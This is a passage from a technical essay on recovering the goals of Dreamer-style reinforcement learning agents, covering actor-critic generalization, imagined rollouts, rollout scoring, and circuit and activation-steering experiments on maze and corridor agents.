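In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic were separate outputs of a shared image-processing network that both helped train. Although they used the same features and learned from the same episodes, they generalized differently. Dreamer's actor and critic are separate networks, but they also take the same input, the latent state, and train largely on the same imagined states. If the coin never moves in those states, nothing in training makes the two networks respond to a moved coin in the same way.

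The actor and critic also differ in what they need to learn. In general, the actor needs features that help it choose actions, while the critic needs features that help it predict returns (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in PPO agents trained on Procgen, the set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The actor and critic had separate image-processing networks. The table shows how much information each network's features carried, compared with those of a shared network.

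| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. If the agent never makes a mistake, the reward still to come depends on how many parts are left, while the right action depends on whether the current part is defective. A critic could therefore predict returns perfectly from features that contain nothing about defects, and someone who studied only those features would not discover what the actor looks for.

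Dreamer's actor and critic can specialize less than those of the agents in the table. Those agents learned to process images from the actor's and critic's own losses. Dreamer's latent state is learned mostly by reconstructing observations, and both networks receive all of it, so they can specialize only in which information they use from it.

The actor and critic also influence each other. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic steered the actor, through the advantages, toward experience that was informative for the critic's task. The actor's features then contained more information about value, mainly because its observations contained more. A Dreamer actor's advantages also come from its critic, so the investigator shouldn't count agreement between the two as two independent pieces of evidence.

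When a goal moves, a Dreamer critic's value estimates can probably stop matching the actor's behavior, but how often this happens is unknown. In Nijjer's Dreamer agent, the critic kept high values for old tasks after the actor had lost a skill, though forgetting caused that mismatch rather than a moved goal.

The closest study of values in a Dreamer agent is by Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their DreamerV2 agent collected food from two patches. The reward in a patch started at 30 per step and fell by about 1 percent with every step the agent stayed, so the agent had to decide when to leave for the other patch. Fonseca and colleagues took 20,000 latent states from the agent's imagined rollouts, arranged them on a two-dimensional map by similarity, and colored each by the critic's value estimate. The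 map shows which imagined states have high values, but not whether the actor's choices follow those values.

In at least three of the four layouts that Fonseca and colleagues tested, the agent tended to stay in a patch longer than is optimal under a standard theory of foraging. An investigator could look for the source of this delay with the one-step comparison, scoring staying and leaving at every step. If leaving scored higher before the actor left, the delay would come from the actor. If staying scored higher until the actor left, the actor would be acting in line with its critic, and the delay would have to come from the values or the world model.

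The CoinRun experiment should be practical to repeat, since Hafner and colleagues have already trained DreamerV3 on Procgen games. For the comparison of images, the investigator would have to remove the coin from the whole sequence leading up to the test rather than from a single image, because the agent has memory and h could still carry information about a coin in earlier images. At the permeable wall, the investigator could also use the reward predictor, which PPO lacks, to check whether the world model still predicts a reward at the spot the actor runs past.

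## What imagined trajectories say about the actor

The reward predictor and the critic each turn a latent state into a number, so an investigator still has to guess what the actor would do in that state. An imagined rollout shows the actions the actor chooses. The investigator can place a trained agent in a given situation, let it act inside its world model, and see which states it reaches.

### Producing a rollout and decoding it

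The investigator starts by running a few recorded observations and actions through the encoder and recurrent network, just as if the agent were acting. The result is a latent state (h_t, z_t) that reflects real images. After that no more images come in, and four operations repeat:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t, z_t), \quad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), \quad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(z \mid h_{t+1}), \quad \hat x_{t+1} = \mathrm{dec}(h_{t+1}, \hat z_{t+1})$$

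The first three operations, in which p is the dynamics predictor, are the same as in Dreamer's training rollouts. The fourth, in which the decoder turns each new latent state into an image, is added for the investigator. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes much the same loop for world models in general and notes that one model can generate rollouts under many policies. An investigator can therefore replace the actor with a fixed list of actions to check what the model predicts for a path the actor never takes.

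The actor and the dynamics predictor both sample, so a single rollout shows only one possible future. Running a few hundred rollouts from the same start shows how often each outcome occurs.

The decoded images may be misleading. In a 64 by 64 color image, a four-pixel coin accounts for 12 of the 12,288 numbers the decoder learned to reproduce, so blurring or omitting the coin adds very little to the decoder's training loss. The actor may also respond to something in the latent state that the image leaves out, or ignore something the image shows clearly.

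### A forecast rather than a plan

A Dreamer agent acts without lookahead, so it has no plan to consult. Its imagined rollouts are forecasts of what the actor would do if the world model were right, though researchers often call them plans. For example, *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that states its plan in words before it acts.

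An imagined rollout is relevant to the actor's goal even if the actor never used that forecast to choose its actions, because the actor produces each action in the rollout and the world model only predicts what follows. In the corridor with the false shortcut, a rollout from cell 1 shows the agent stepping left and landing on the coin. The landing is an error, but the actor really does step left in cell 1. Every imagined action shows how this actor responds to that latent state, whether or not the state could ever arise.

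Rollouts from recorded states also resemble the experience the actor trained on. They show the kind of episode that training rewarded, at least at the latest checkpoint.

The objection is right that a rollout ending at the coin doesn't show that the actor represents the coin or is trying to reach it, because an actor that outputs "right" in every cell produces the same rollout. Rollouts are easy to generate, but the simulator may be inaccurate, and the investigator still has to work out which goal fits the behavior.

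### Predicting the next actions of planners and non-planners

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how good such forecasts are compared with reading the agent's internal computations. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get them permanently stuck. They trained four agents, which they sorted into explicit planners, implicit planners and non-planners.

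| Agent | Type | How it chooses an action | What the predictor received from inside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planner | Searches a learned model with a hand-designed method | The most visited imagined sequence |
| Thinker | Explicit planner | Learns for itself how to query a learned model | All imagined sequences and a summary of the search |
| DRC | Implicit planner | Runs a recurrent network several times per action | The network's hidden states |
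| IMPALA | Non-planner | Runs an ordinary network once | The last convolutional layer |

DRC has no world model, but it plays better when it gets more computation before acting, which is a sign of planning. Dreamer fits none of the three types neatly. It has a learned world model but doesn't use it to act, so its actor could resemble either DRC or IMPALA.

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if it got all five right. Another task was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. The tile had no effect on the game.

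With 50,000 training examples, the predictor got 40 percent of MuZero's action sequences right from the current state and action alone. Access to MuZero's plan raised this to 87 percent, and Thinker's plans helped about as much. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions but not of the blue tile, perhaps because the tile never affects reward, so training doesn't push agents to represent it.

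The researchers also trained a world model alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent, ran the agent in it for five steps, and gave the rollout to the predictor. The resulting predictions were better than those made from the explicit planners' own plans. So an agent that never looks ahead can be easier to predict than one that does, if the world model used to simulate it is accurate enough.

Chung and colleagues tested how the quality of the world model affects these predictions by degrading the models in three ways: they shrank the network, made a quarter of the agent's actions do nothing, or displayed the character up to one step from its true position. The small model let a box pass through a wall and lost the blue tile. In the other two settings, the character faded or vanished from the predicted images. Action predictions generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulating the agent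 than when they came from the planners' plans. Results for the blue tile were mixed. The researchers suggest that a planner can make usable plans without predicting every detail, while an agent simulated in a poor model receives inputs it has never seen and behaves erratically.

They mention Dreamer as an exception to one requirement of their method. A simulated agent needs the kind of input it normally receives, which for most agents means full images or game states. Dreamer's actor takes latent states, which its world model already predicts, so an investigator doesn't have to train a new model. The actor also learned on imagined states, including their errors, so it might be less easily confused by them than DRC or IMPALA. But if the world model is inaccurate, the actor could behave normally in a simulation that doesn't match the real environment, which would be harder to notice than confused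 behavior.

Rollouts can also predict how whole episodes end. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dreamer's type of world model to find situations in which a trained agent fails. The model starts from a description of the situation, such as a parking layout, imagines episodes, and outputs a failure score. On parking layouts with starting positions outside the training range, its average precision, which measures how well it ranks failures above successes, was 0.203, compared with 0.083 for the best method that predicted failure directly from the layout. For parking slots the agent had never used, the average precisions were 0.067 and 0.058, not a significant difference.

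These scores are low in absolute terms, but the models can still save a lot of testing. When the researchers used an ensemble of ten such models to propose 50 parking layouts, the agent failed in an average of 14.5 that weren't already recorded as failures, compared with 0.5 when layouts were chosen at random.

*DreamTest* runs an imitation of the agent's policy in imagination, not the policy itself. The imitation is trained on the agent's training log, much of which comes from earlier versions of the agent. When Xu and colleagues ran the final agent in the recorded situations, the outcome differed from the recorded one in 2, 8 and 10 percent of cases in their three environments. Someone investigating a Dreamer agent has the final actor and should run that instead of an imitation.

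### Rollouts turned into explanations

In Barker and Leonetti's method, Somniloquy, a hand-written program called the narrator uses the simulator's true state to describe what happens in each stretch of real experience. A transformer then learns to produce the same description from the matching latent states. After training, it can also describe imagined states, which have no corresponding true state.

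To test the descriptions, they generated 16-step rollouts, translated them, carried out the same plans in the environment and compared each translation with the narrator's account. They measured the overlap in wording with BLEU-4, a metric from machine translation. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, with the world held fixed throughout each training run, and lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen. In a grid world with random teleporters, they translated 30 rollouts from each starting state, and the share of translations that mentioned each destination was fairly close to its true probability.

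The test carries out an imagined plan, whereas Dreamer normally lets the actor choose again after every new observation. The test therefore mainly shows how well the model and translator describe the results of given actions. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that when a description is wrong, they can't tell whether the world model or the translator caused the error.

The translator can also learn a proxy, just as the actor can. Suppose the narrator produces the sentence "the agent reaches the coin" whenever the agent does so, and the coin is always in cell 5 during training. A translator that produces this sentence whenever the agent is in cell 5 then makes no mistakes. If the coin moves to cell 2 and the actor walks to the empty end of the corridor, the translator may still produce the sentence, and an investigator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the actor seeks the coin.

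By default, training the translator also changes the world model's latent state. In the kitchen this seemed to improve the agent's performance, so the agent being explained differs from the one that would have existed without the translator. Blocking this influence gave similar translations and is the safer choice for studying an agent without altering it.

One existing experiment would make a good test of goal recovery. Four actors were trained inside a single frozen world model, each to reach a different object: a red key, a blue ball, a green ball or a purple box. After 100 updates, all four succeeded in every test in the real environment. An investigator could be given the actors unlabeled and try to match each to its object from rollouts alone. However, the objects never moved during training, so the investigator couldn't distinguish "go to the red key" from "go to that spot" without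 moving the key.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explain a DreamerV3 agent's behavior to users who wonder why it didn't take some other action. An ordinary world model can show what that action would have led to. They added a reverse world model, which learns from the same recordings played backward and predicts the previous state. Given the action the user wanted and its result, the reverse model generates an image of how the world should have looked for the agent to choose that action.

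Researchers trained agents to make coffee in a version of Crafter that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object. Seventy people watched the agents fail and tried to identify what had changed from 16 combinations of object and event. Those who also saw the generated images were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the others, and took no longer to answer.

The images clearly helped people spot the tampering, but it is less clear that they describe the actor, because the reverse model doesn't use it. Suppose the coin is in cell 2, the agent steps right from cell 3, and a user asks why it didn't step left. Stepping left would have put the agent in cell 2. A perfect reverse model would trace this back to an agent in cell 3 with the coin in cell 2, which is the situation the user is asking about. A model trained only on images with the coin in cell 5 might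 put it back there. An actor that always goes right steps right in both situations, so neither image shows what would have changed its choice. A simple check would be to encode the generated image and see whether the actor now chooses the other action, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Intended outcomes and what training erases

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) study agents that choose actions by their estimated values. They try to identify which future states led an agent to prefer an action, and argue that some explanations cannot be recovered after training.

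The proof uses a small example. From the starting state, one action leads to state 1 and another to state 2. Each of these states has one action with a reward of 2 and another with a reward of 1, so the best route through either state earns 2. An agent that has learned this gives the starting state a value of 2. That value doesn't show which route the agent expects to follow, because it is a sum of future rewards with no record of where they came from.

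The remedy of Yau and colleagues is to keep that information during training. Next to each value they store a belief map, H, which records how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the learning rule updates a value, it updates the map in the same way:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

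Here α is the step size, 𝟏 marks the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. If the values and maps all start at zero, multiplying each entry in a map by its reward and summing the results gives exactly the learned value. In the training corridor, the finished map for stepping right from cell 3 contains 1 for that step and 0.9 for stepping right from cell 4. Only the step from cell 4 earns a reward, so the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

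Belief maps can differ from what the agent goes on to do. One of their blackjack agents learned from a small, fixed set of games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it had learned to expect to go bust too often. Simulating the agent in the real game would have revealed the caution but not the false expectation behind it. (The exact match between maps and values holds only for agents that store their values in a table. With neural networks it becomes approximate.)

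The proof concerns someone who has only the values, but a Dreamer investigator also has the actor and the world model, and can run the actor in the world model to see which route it takes. Unlike a simulation in the real environment, this rollout will reflect the world model's false predictions. But it reflects the predictions of the final model, and the actor's behavior may come from rollouts that an earlier model generated. Those rollouts can be recovered only if someone saved them, or at least the checkpoints, during training.

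Even a complete record would not show whether the actor in the training corridor was after the coin or the right-hand end.

Rollouts also show intended outcomes and side effects without distinguishing them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome for another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. A robot surgeon whose patient dies didn't intend the death, because withholding surgery would not become just as good if it were certain to kill the patient too. In the corridor, an investigator can test whether the actor intends to reach a coin by placing a second coin in cell 2 while the agent is in cell 3. A coin-seeker should now prefer to step left, because that coin is closer. If the actor still goes right, reaching a coin is a poor description of its goal.

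### The moved coin in imagination

The same kind of change makes a systematic test. For the corridor, it goes as follows.

1. The investigator lists the starts at which the candidate goals disagree. With the coin in one of cells 1 to 4 and the agent in another of them, there are 12 arrangements. In six of them the agent is to the right of the coin, so a coin-seeker steps left and an actor that goes right steps right.
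2. For each arrangement the investigator produces an image, by resetting the simulator or editing a recording, makes the same change to any earlier images in the sequence, and encodes them all.
3. The investigator decodes the latent state straight away. If the coin appears in its old place or not at all, the encoder has probably lost it, and the test can't show whether the actor would follow it.
4. The actor runs in imagination for about 15 steps, a few hundred times per start. The investigator records the first action, where each rollout ends, and where the coin is at every step.
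5. The investigator repeats all this with the coin back in cell 5, and with some irrelevant change of similar size, such as a differently colored tile. An actor that responds just as strongly to the tile may only be reacting to an unfamiliar image.
6. Where possible, the investigator checks a sample of the results in the real environment.

The first action deserves special attention because it is the only one that depends on a real image. If the coin was always in cell 5 in the world model's training data, the model might put it back there on the first imagined step.

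| Actor | World model | First step, six starts | Final position, six starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | Keeps the coin in place | Left | The moved coin |
| Seeks the coin | Returns the coin to cell 5 | Left | Cell 5 |
| Always steps right | Either | Right | Cell 5 |

In the middle row, the actor steps toward the coin, the coin jumps to the other end of the corridor, and the actor turns around and follows it. Someone counting only final positions would conclude that the actor goes right. More rollouts wouldn't help, since they all share the same error. Replacing the actor with the single action "left" from cell 3 exposes the problem, because the model then fails to predict a reward for walking onto the coin.

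No one appears to have published this test for a Dreamer actor. The closest example uses a two-armed robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) edited camera images to add new objects, distractions or backgrounds, ran robot policies from those images inside a video model, and then built similar scenes for the real robot. For their best policy, predicted and real success rates across the different kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86. New objects were the hardest change and distracting toys the easiest.

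The videos also suggested why the policy failed with new objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a familiar object from training, and much of its failure with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern. A success rate alone would have shown only that the policy did badly. The pattern is evidence of a preference for familiar objects over the ones named in the instructions, though it comes from imagined videos. In a separate search for unsafe behavior, the researchers did reproduce their findings on the real robot, including a case where the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for a block.

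Their rollouts lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Dreamer's standard 15 steps may be even shorter relative to the task. If the coin is 40 steps away, an actor heading for it can look much like one that is wandering. Longer rollouts accumulate more error, so it may be better to start many short ones from different points of a real episode.

World models can underestimate or overestimate a policy's success. Choromanski and colleagues found that their model predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their video model underestimated a policy whose behavior was in the model's training data, predicting success rates of 0.69 instead of 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.16 instead of 0.47 on another. When they added noise to the policy's actions, the model greatly overestimated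 the success rate.

| Noise added to the policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The order is right, although the uncertainties are large enough that this could be partly luck. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar overestimation of success, with baseline world models showing robots completing grasps that had failed. On the trend line for those models, a policy that never succeeds has a predicted success rate of about 9 percent. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

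The corridor test deliberately puts the coin somewhere unfamiliar, so the generous kind of error is a real risk. If an actor collects the imagined coin in 30 percent of rollouts, that figure means little without a comparison, such as the same actor collecting it in 90 percent of rollouts when the coin is in cell 5, or a different actor never collecting it in the same model.

### Ranking rollouts without being misled

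Sorting thousands of rollouts by score and watching the best ones can mislead an investigator if the scoring method is poor. Nijjer faced the same problem in restoring a DreamerV3 actor's lost skill, because the actor learned by imitating its highest-scoring rollouts, and two plausible ways of scoring them failed badly.

The original score added up the discounted predicted rewards and the critic's value for the last state. This worked on long tasks but not on LavaGap, where an episode takes about ten steps and a rollout lasts 15. On LavaGap, 99.7 percent of rollouts reached a predicted ending before their last step. The score still included the steps after that ending, where the latent states were unlike any the world model had trained on and the critic's output was noise, so an agent that walked into lava could outrank one that reached the goal. Between 10 and 38 percent of the rollouts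 the actor imitated on this task ended in lava.

Nijjer measured the problem with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and this one had between 0.49 and 0.56. (*DreamTest* avoids the problem by weighting its failure prediction at each step by the probability that the episode ends there.)

One attempted fix weighted rewards by the predicted chance that the episode would continue. On long tasks this gave an AUC of 0.004, an almost completely reversed ranking. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the weighting suppressed the reward for success, while rollouts that wandered without reaching the goal kept the critic's optimistic estimate of future reward.

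The corridor shows how this can happen. The coin is in cell 5, and two four-step rollouts start in cell 3. One steps right twice and collects the coin. The other moves back and forth and ends in cell 3, where the critic's value is 0.9. If the score multiplies each reward by the chance that the episode continues afterward, the coin adds 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 0, because collecting it ends the episode. The second rollout scores higher, at 0.9⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.59.

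Nijjer's solution puts achieved reward first:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t p_t r_t, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } G > 0.3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \text{score} = B + G + \gamma^H p_H v(s_H)$$

G is the discounted reward that the rollout achieved, B is a bonus for achieving a reward, H here is the length of the rollout, and p_t is the probability that the episode is still going when step t begins. The reward for the episode's final step therefore counts in full, and later rewards don't count. The bonus of 10 ranks every rollout that achieved a reward above every rollout that was only expected to reach one later. In the corridor, the rollout that collects the coin now scores 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, and the one that wanders still scores 0.59.

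This rule had an AUC of 1.0 on both short and long tasks, but the success labels also came from the imagined outcomes, so a rollout that reached a falsely predicted reward would count as a success. The actor's returns are better evidence. In the three runs, its LavaGap return was above the pass mark in 27, 19 and 42 percent of later evaluations with the original score, and in 95, 100 and 67 percent with the new rule.

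An investigator should likewise cut each rollout off at its predicted end and keep the rewards it achieved separate from the critic's value estimates. The threshold of 0.3 suits tasks with a single reward of about 1 and would need changing for other tasks. Testing a score on rollouts whose outcome is obvious from the decoded images, before relying on it, takes little effort and can catch a reversed ranking.

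Ranking imagined rollouts by score can mislead someone who wants to know the actor's goal, even when the scores are correct. Suppose the coin is in cell 2, the agent is in cell 3, and the actor always tries to step right. The world model handles the moved coin correctly. The randomness built into DreamerV3's output makes the agent step left about once in 200 attempts, so about five of 1,000 rollouts collect the coin by accident, and a correct ranking puts those five at the top. Anyone who watched only those five would see an agent that turns back for the coin every time. The top rollouts show which outcomes the reward predictor scores highly. To find out what the actor tends to do, the investigator has to count outcomes across all 1,000 rollouts, including the 995 or so in which the agent walks away from the coin.

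## What the actor network's own weights and activations say

Counting rollouts shows where an actor tends to go, but not which part of the latent state makes it go there. An investigator who has the agent's files can inspect and change every weight and every activation (intermediate result) in the network.

A miniature actor for the corridor helps to show what such an inspection can find. Let d be the coin's cell minus the agent's cell, and let the actor compute

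$$\text{log-odds of stepping right} = 5 + 8d$$

In training the coin is always to the right, so d is at least 1, the log-odds of stepping right are at least 13, and the actor almost always steps right. With the coin in cell 2 and the agent in cell 3, d is −1, the log-odds are −3, and the actor steps left about 95 percent of the time. The actor follows the coin because the weight of 8 makes its choice depend on the coin's position, while the constant 5 biases it toward stepping right wherever the coin is.

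### Which inputs change the action

The measurement that takes the least compute is a gradient like those used for the critic's attribution maps, but of the action instead of the value. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) computes this gradient for DreamerV3 back to the image pixels.

One paper is about how to stop world models from wasting capacity on irrelevant detail. In one of its environments, a simulated cheetah runs in front of a grid of colored squares. The elapsed time and the agent's previous action determine which of 2,500 patterns the grid shows. Ordinary DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background accurately but not the cheetah, and it performed poorly.

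Hutson and colleagues add up the components of the actor's average action and take the gradient of that sum with respect to each pixel. Because the raw gradients are noisy, they cap the largest 1 percent and average the absolute values over each object outlined by a separate segmentation model. They then give objects with large averages more weight in the world model's training. The resulting maps highlighted the cheetah, and sometimes only its rear leg, when that was the only leg near the ground.

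This is reasonable evidence of what the actor uses, but not of its goal, since a cheetah trained to run backward would need to track the same leg. The method also changes the agent, because the world model gets better at encoding whatever the actor already responds to. An investigator studying a finished agent would compute the maps without training the agent further.

Hutson and colleagues expected the actor's gradient to be more informative than the critic's, because a critic might need to know little more than whether the body has flipped over, while an actor needs the distance from a leg to the ground. Their results don't clearly support this. The variant that scored best against the colored squares used the critic's gradient without the averaging over objects, although its scores also varied the most.

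The recipe needs a change to work on discrete actions. The probabilities of stepping left and right always add up to 1, so their sum has a slope of zero for every pixel. The investigator has to pick one action and should take the slope of its log-odds instead of its probability. In the training corridor with the agent in cell 4, the miniature actor's probability of stepping right changes at a rate of only about 0.00002 per cell as the coin moves, because the probability is already so close to 1. On a map of that slope, the coin would appear to have no effect on the actor. The log-odds have a slope of 8.

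### A circuit in 0.16 percent of the parameters

Gradients rank the inputs but don't show which weights produce the output. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the subnetworks, or circuits, that the agent uses to store memories and act on them. The search is differentiable, so it uses gradient descent to select which parameters to keep. Methods of this kind typically multiply each parameter by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1, penalize the sum of the factors, and end with a mask that keeps some parameters and sets the rest to zero.

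The agent retained full task performance with as little as 0.16 percent of its original parameters. In an agent the size of Nijjer's, which has 18.8 million parameters in the world model and actor, that would be about 30,000 parameters. Some of these must be in the recurrent network, since the actor has no memory of its own.

Sobotka also found that the circuits emerge early in training, and that applying them as masks to undertrained agents improved those agents. If deleting weights can improve an agent, then choosing the mask is itself a form of training, and the search may produce a cleaner mechanism than the one the full agent uses. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the performance comes from the choice of mask.

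Sobotka then edited the agent's behavior by making gradient-based changes to the circuits, which succeeded 90 percent of the time on average. This shows that changing these parameters can control what the agent does. But enough gradient updates to almost any part of a network can change its output, so an investigator would want to compare these edits with edits to a random set of parameters of the same size before concluding that the behavior normally comes from these circuits.

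Finding a circuit that controls behavior does not directly reveal a goal. An investigator could not read "reach the coin" straight off the 30,000 parameters, and a search for the smallest circuit can even remove the goal. In the miniature actor, deleting the weight of 8 makes the log-odds 5 everywhere, so the actor steps right 99.3 percent of the time. Its return from cell 1 in the training corridor falls by only about half a percent. A search that rewards small circuits would probably delete the weight despite that loss, producing a circuit that goes right wherever the coin is, even though the original actor follows the coin.

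The problem is that the search has to preserve the score in training. If it instead had to preserve the full actor's action probabilities in a set of states, including some where the coin has been moved, it would have to keep the weight of 8. But the investigator would first need to think of moving the coin.

Memory circuits suggest a good experiment for the corridor where the lights go out. The agent sees the coin in cell 5, the corridor goes dark when the agent is in cell 3, and the investigator changes the coin's stored position to cell 2. An actor that follows the coin should then turn left, while one that always steps right should keep going right. The test is cleaner in the dark because, in the light, the next image would tend to correct the edit.

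### Redirecting a maze agent by changing one activation

The most detailed experiments of this kind concern an agent with no world model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

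Mini and colleagues first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. That is odd for an agent maximizing discounted reward, because walls can add steps to the path and straight-line distance ignores them. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals, with the maze determining which one it pursues.

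They then looked for activations that track the cheese's position. The network has 15 convolutional layers, and about halfway through, its activations form 128 grids (channels) of 16 by 16 numbers. They found 11 channels by eye that were active wherever the cheese was, and tested them by replacing their activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the choice mainly through the cheese's position, but also through some other information they carry.

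The best-known result came from an even smaller change, setting one activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, to a large positive value. This often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top right, and the agent sometimes ignored the edit just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect as the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a target. Averaged over the squares of 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1 percent of the time, and at 0.695 about 3 percent, although it can also arrive after a detour. Putting cheese on the target square worked better than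 either edit, so the network must have other ways of following cheese that the 11 channels don't cover.

### Changing the goal or changing where the cheese seems to be

A reader of the maze work asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, since it might only record where the cheese is. Changing that record would redirect the agent without changing its goal, much as moving a pin on someone's map would send them to the wrong address.

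One of the maze researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the circuit that draws the agent to whatever place the channel marks, and that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that don't look like motivation. Both positions are reasonable, but the reader's distinction matters for recovering a goal, because editing the marked location shows that the agent tends to go where cheese seems to be but doesn't change that tendency.

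Another experiment fits the reader's interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and took the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the network no longer detected any. Adding it had no effect. If the vector measured the strength of a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go for it. A vector that marks the presence of cheese would behave as this one did, because the cheese was already there. With a similar vector for the top-right corner, adding it drew the agent to the corner and subtracting it had no effect.

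Dreamer's design makes the two kinds of edit easier to separate. If an investigator changes the latent state, runs the decoder, and sees that the coin has moved in the picture, the edit changed what the world model represents. An edit to the actor's hidden layers changes neither the latent state nor the picture, so any change in behavior has to come from something the actor computes, though that could still be the actor's own copy of the coin's position. Finding the right activations would be harder than in the maze network, because Dreamer's actor takes in a vector rather than a grid where a coin would show up as a bright spot. The investigator would have to find them by subtracting activations, as with the cheese vector.

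Labels such as "cheese channel" may also stop being accurate when the agent changes targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a maze agent that has to reach several targets in turn. As the agent switches targets, its network tends to reuse the same patterns across channels instead of keeping a channel for each target.

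Steering can also create a preference that training never produced. In *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), a small policy learns only to get from a start square to a goal square in a grid with two routes, and the researchers introduce a preference for one route afterward. The older methods in their comparison contrast activations from successful trips along the two routes. Their own method computes offsets for two hidden layers with one gradient update and leaves the weights fixed. If an investigator can make an agent favor the upper route this way, it would be a mistake to conclude that a liking for the upper route was in there all along. (The same goes for Sobotka's edits.)

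### An attempt that mostly failed

A researcher inspired by the maze work tried to redirect an agent in Craftax, a game related to Crafter in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO for a billion steps without a world model.

The first approach was to look for the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes predicted a list of likely goals and subgoals with high accuracy, but probes on the raw observations were just as accurate. In Craftax, the situation and inventory often make it clear what to do next, so the probes may not have found anything the agent had worked out for itself. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

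The second approach worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted a small share of the changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. The researcher interpreted this to mean that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which one can strengthen, but apparently no general planning process that one could redirect to a new goal.

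I think even this may overstate the evidence about the original agent. The new weights came from retraining, so the transplant shows how compactly one can store a new behavior. The original agent may have had no cow-hunting goal to strengthen.

The probe result doesn't hold for every agent. Other researchers trained linear probes to predict the future moves of DRC, the recurrent Sokoban player that appears to plan, and they could control what it did next by using those probes to edit its hidden state. A Dreamer actor could resemble either agent, though its network has no loop for refining a plan before acting.

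### Two predictions about DreamerV3 in the maze

The maze results led to a forum exchange about Dreamer. A commenter suspected that the maze network was too weak to be informative about smarter agents, and that a better-trained one would look more like a simple cheese-finder. One of the maze researchers thought weakness was unlikely to be the explanation, because the network already got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer.

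They made this concrete by predicting how often DreamerV3, trained in the same mazes, would reach the cheese in the test mazes. The original agent in the write-up reached it about 69 percent of the time.

| DreamerV3's success rate in test mazes | Commenter | Maze researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Above 69% | Expected this | Would not find it surprising |
| Above 90% | Would bet at even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
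| Above 99% | About a 20% chance | Would be very surprised |

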